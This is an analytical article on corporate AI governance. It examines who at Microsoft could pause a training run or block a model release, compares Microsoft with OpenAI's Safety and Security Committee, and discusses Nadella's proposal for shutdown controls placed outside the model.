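Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, reports that Hugh Johnston, who chairs the audit committee, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, will leave the board in December 2026. Hoffman also founded the AI company Inflection with Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and once sat on OpenAI's board. His departure will remove a personal tie between the board and Suleyman, but the board will also lose a director who knows AI well.

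### Who could halt a training run

Microsoft has not disclosed how many Executive Officers there are, whether they vote, or whether one refusal is enough to block a release. If the officers are Smith and Scott, no published rule would settle a disagreement between them about a model. It is also unknown whether Crampton can veto a release, or whether Suleyman could appeal a refusal to Nadella.

Even less is known about who could stop a model during training. In the framework, Microsoft promises to pause development if it cannot reduce a risk enough, but does not say who would order the pause. The Executive Officers' written role begins when they receive a recommendation to deploy a model, which could be months after the danger first appeared.

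Suppose Microsoft is three weeks into a training run as large as the one for MAI-Base-2, which used 16,000 chips. A routine screening shows an unexpected jump in the model's ability to work alone, and the researchers want a week to investigate. Pausing is technically simple, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. But a week's pause would leave about 2.7 million chip-hours unused, worth almost $11 million at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour.

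A researcher is unlikely to order such a pause without clear permission. Farhadi and Suleyman presumably could, but they are also responsible for finishing the model. The framework allows for a "pause" and review at this stage, but there is no named person who can order one and does not depend on the run's success.

Microsoft may have settled these questions internally. The EU's code of practice, which Microsoft signed, asks developers to assign clear responsibility for managing serious risks throughout the company. The European Commission's AI Office may therefore have a fuller account than the public.

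### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, has written authority to stop a release. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

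The committee's authority became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit with a stated mission. To restructure without a legal challenge, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Kathy Jennings of Delaware published her conditions in a statement of no objection on 28 October, the day OpenAI and Microsoft announced their new agreement. Rob Bonta of California set out similar terms in a memorandum of understanding.

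Under these conditions, the committee stays with the nonprofit. It can require OpenAI to add safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the for-profit company's board but can observe its meetings. When the for-profit's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

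The committee's power to stop a model that hasn't crossed a threshold is especially valuable. For example, OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion as a dangerous capability, so a highly manipulative model might not cross any of its thresholds. The committee could still stop it. At Microsoft, an Executive Officer could presumably refuse to release such a model too, but no rule would protect that decision from commercial pressure.

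The committee is the last of several checks at OpenAI. A staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who can also decide without it. OpenAI's safety framework then allows the board to "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action", a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote.

This authority may have limited effect. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until certain safeguards were in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed one. The committee's members are part-time directors who depend on OpenAI's staff for information. The conditions also give the committee oversight of model development, but its explicit stopping power concerns releases, and it is less clear whether it could halt a training run.

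Still, the difference affects Microsoft's own products. Before Copilot uses a new OpenAI model, a committee outside OpenAI's management has the authority to stop that model. No equivalent body has that authority over a model Microsoft trains for the same product.

### Why only OpenAI has a written authority

The committee's power to stop models came from conditions that Jennings and Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, attached to OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's new agreement with Microsoft was part of the same deal but was not the source of that power. Attorneys general protect charitable assets, and OpenAI began as a charity incorporated in Delaware with its headquarters in California. Jennings and Bonta had leverage because they could have asked a court to block the restructuring.

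They had no similar leverage over Microsoft, an ordinary business that was acquiring a stake in the restructured company and did not have to change its own governance to do so. OpenAI had little reason to use its bargaining power to get a safety committee inside Microsoft, and Microsoft had no commercial reason to offer one.

OpenAI also already had a committee to preserve. Kolter said that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Microsoft had no comparable body, and the gap was easy to overlook in October 2025, when the company had only just become free to build AGI. That explanation is weaker now that Microsoft has trained MAI-Base-2.

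Company law does little to prevent Microsoft's board from stopping a model's release. Directors have to act in the interests of a profit-making company, but courts generally defer to honest business judgements, and a catastrophic release would badly hurt shareholders. The board could give one of its committees a veto over releases by passing a resolution.

### How Microsoft's governance compares

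The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed public comparison of these arrangements. It gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. On each of the 65 criteria, a company scores 0% if its framework does not mention the practice and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Definite commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

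Microsoft scored 25% for governance, more than it got for identifying or analysing risks but less than its 28% for treating them. The median for governance was 20%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 49%. A company that copied the best promise made by any of the twelve companies on every governance criterion would score 75%, which the study calls the "peer ceiling".

Microsoft's 25% hides large differences between the criteria. These are the most relevant to stopping a model:

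| Governance criterion | Microsoft | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who own the risk | 75% | 75% (Microsoft) |
| Management committee for AI risk | 0% | 90% (G42) |
| Executive risk officer | 25% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| People who can challenge management's decisions | 10% or less | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) |
| Internal audit | 50% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| External audit | 10% | 90% (G42) |
| Board committee for AI risk | 10% or less | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |
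| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Ways for staff to raise concerns | 75% | 90% (Anthropic, G42) |

Microsoft scored well on whether executives had responsibility and whether staff could speak up, but poorly on whether anyone could challenge or overrule those executives. It received the highest score, 90%, for describing its governance structure, although it had not named the people who make the final decision.

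The gap between the peer ceiling and the median was 55 percentage points, the widest of the four areas, compared with only 22 points for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies still lack good methods for analysing AI risk, whereas banks, airlines and nuclear operators have used risk officers, board committees and auditors for decades. If that is right, the newness of AI safety science is a much weaker excuse for Microsoft's governance than for its vague capability thresholds.

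The scores measure written commitments, so a company whose committee never refused anything could still score well. SaferAI, which produced the study, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company with several of the top scores in the table. Microsoft's scores are for its 2025 text, but the main weakness remains in the 2026 version, which gives no executive a stated veto and no board committee a stated power over releases.

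### Options for a stopping authority

The quickest change would be to give a named officer the power to stop both training and releases. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer who approved relevant training and deployment decisions and made sure safety work had enough resources. Microsoft could give similar powers to Crampton. She could order a pause within hours, probably faster than a board committee could, and staff would know whom to call.

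An officer works for the managers she might have to oppose. If Nadella could dismiss her for stopping a profitable launch, her veto would depend on his willingness to accept it. Microsoft could reduce this problem by requiring the board's consent to dismiss her and letting her report to the board directly, not through Smith or Nadella. Anthropic addressed the opposite danger, an officer who breaks the rules, by promising a way for staff complaints about the officer to reach the board.

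A board committee with a veto would be more independent of management. Naver, a South Korean technology company, leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk management committee. At Microsoft, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee could take on this role, though it would need technical advisers and time to study each case. Microsoft could send it only the models rated high or critical before safeguards, rather than thousands of products, and require the committee's agreement before releasing them.

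Directors meet only occasionally, however, so they could not supervise a training run day to day. They also get most of their information from management. A committee that saw only the file prepared for the Executive Officers would probably repeat the officers' mistakes, so it would need the right to question the testers and order more tests.

A joint body with OpenAI would bring in people who have assessed very capable models. The two companies have tried this before with the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft reportedly bypassed in India. The conflict of interest would be worse now that they compete, because OpenAI could gain from delaying a Microsoft model. Microsoft would also have to show OpenAI confidential test results and launch plans, which might breach competition law. OpenAI's experts could be useful as advisers, but giving OpenAI a veto is the least attractive of these options.

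Outside review avoids that conflict. G42 has promised yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised third-party reviews roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. An auditor who checks only procedures could confirm that the Executive Officers had received a complete file on a model, even if the model was far too dangerous to release.

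A yearly audit also comes too late to stop a particular model. A reviewer would need access before release, and an objection would need to have consequences. Microsoft could, for example, promise not to release a model over a reviewer's objection unless the board published its reasons. It already has testing agreements with the US and British government institutes, but a public agency might not want formal responsibility for a company's launches.

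A named officer and a board committee would work well together because the officer could pause a training run at short notice, and the committee could block a release that management wanted. Outside reviewers could give both of them evidence that did not come from the model's developers.

### The case for leaving the decision to management

Senior managers know more about a model than part-time directors do, and they can act on that knowledge. Nadella can stop a product, move engineers to fix it and tell customers about the delay, while a committee can only refuse approval. Managers also have to consider the harm that delay can cause. For example, a security model that finds software flaws protects nobody while its approval is pending.

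Adding a veto makes both justified and mistaken stops more likely. Suppose one reviewer wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones. If a second, equally good reviewer must also agree, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two together approve only 4% of dangerous models but reject 19% of safe ones. If both rely on the same test results, they will make many of the same mistakes, and the safety benefit will be smaller.

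A second decision-maker can also weaken responsibility, since each may assume the other has checked the difficult parts. Those with formal power may also be unable to use it effectively when it is most needed. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the authority to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors, including Microsoft, backed him.

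These are good reasons to keep managers in charge of proposing and preparing a release, but weaker reasons to give them the only vote. The people who know a model best often have the most to gain from launching it, and the framework's qualitative thresholds leave them a lot of room for interpretation. A false alarm may do more harm than a missed fault in an ordinary product, but missing the danger in a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be much worse than a few weeks' delay. It therefore makes sense to accept more false alarms for such a model.

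### Nadella's emergency brake

Nadella made a related argument about the AI models companies use in an essay he posted on X on 10 October 2026. He proposed treating advanced models as insider risks, much as a company treats a powerful employee who could make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. He wrote that an authorised person "should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

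He wants the controls to be outside the model, so that it cannot change its own permissions. No model should check its own work, and every important action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. He also argues that a company remains responsible for what a model does even if the model's provider has promised it is safe.

Microsoft says its tools let its customers' administrators block an AI agent or require human approval before it takes a sensitive action, and its updated security practices cover reliable shutdown mechanisms. The draft code of conduct would require MAI models to accept an order to stop.

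Nadella's proposal covers a model in use inside a company, so it does not establish who can stop a release or a training run. It also lets each company decide who is authorised to stop the model. Pausing a large training run delays the work of a whole division, whereas an administrator loses little by stopping an agent halfway through a report.

His reasoning applies to Microsoft's own models too. If a model should not verify its own work, the division that built it should not have the final say on whether it is safe. If a customer should always have someone who can shut a model down, the company training it should too. To meet that standard, Microsoft would have to name someone outside Suleyman's division who can pause a training run, and a deputy for when that person is away.
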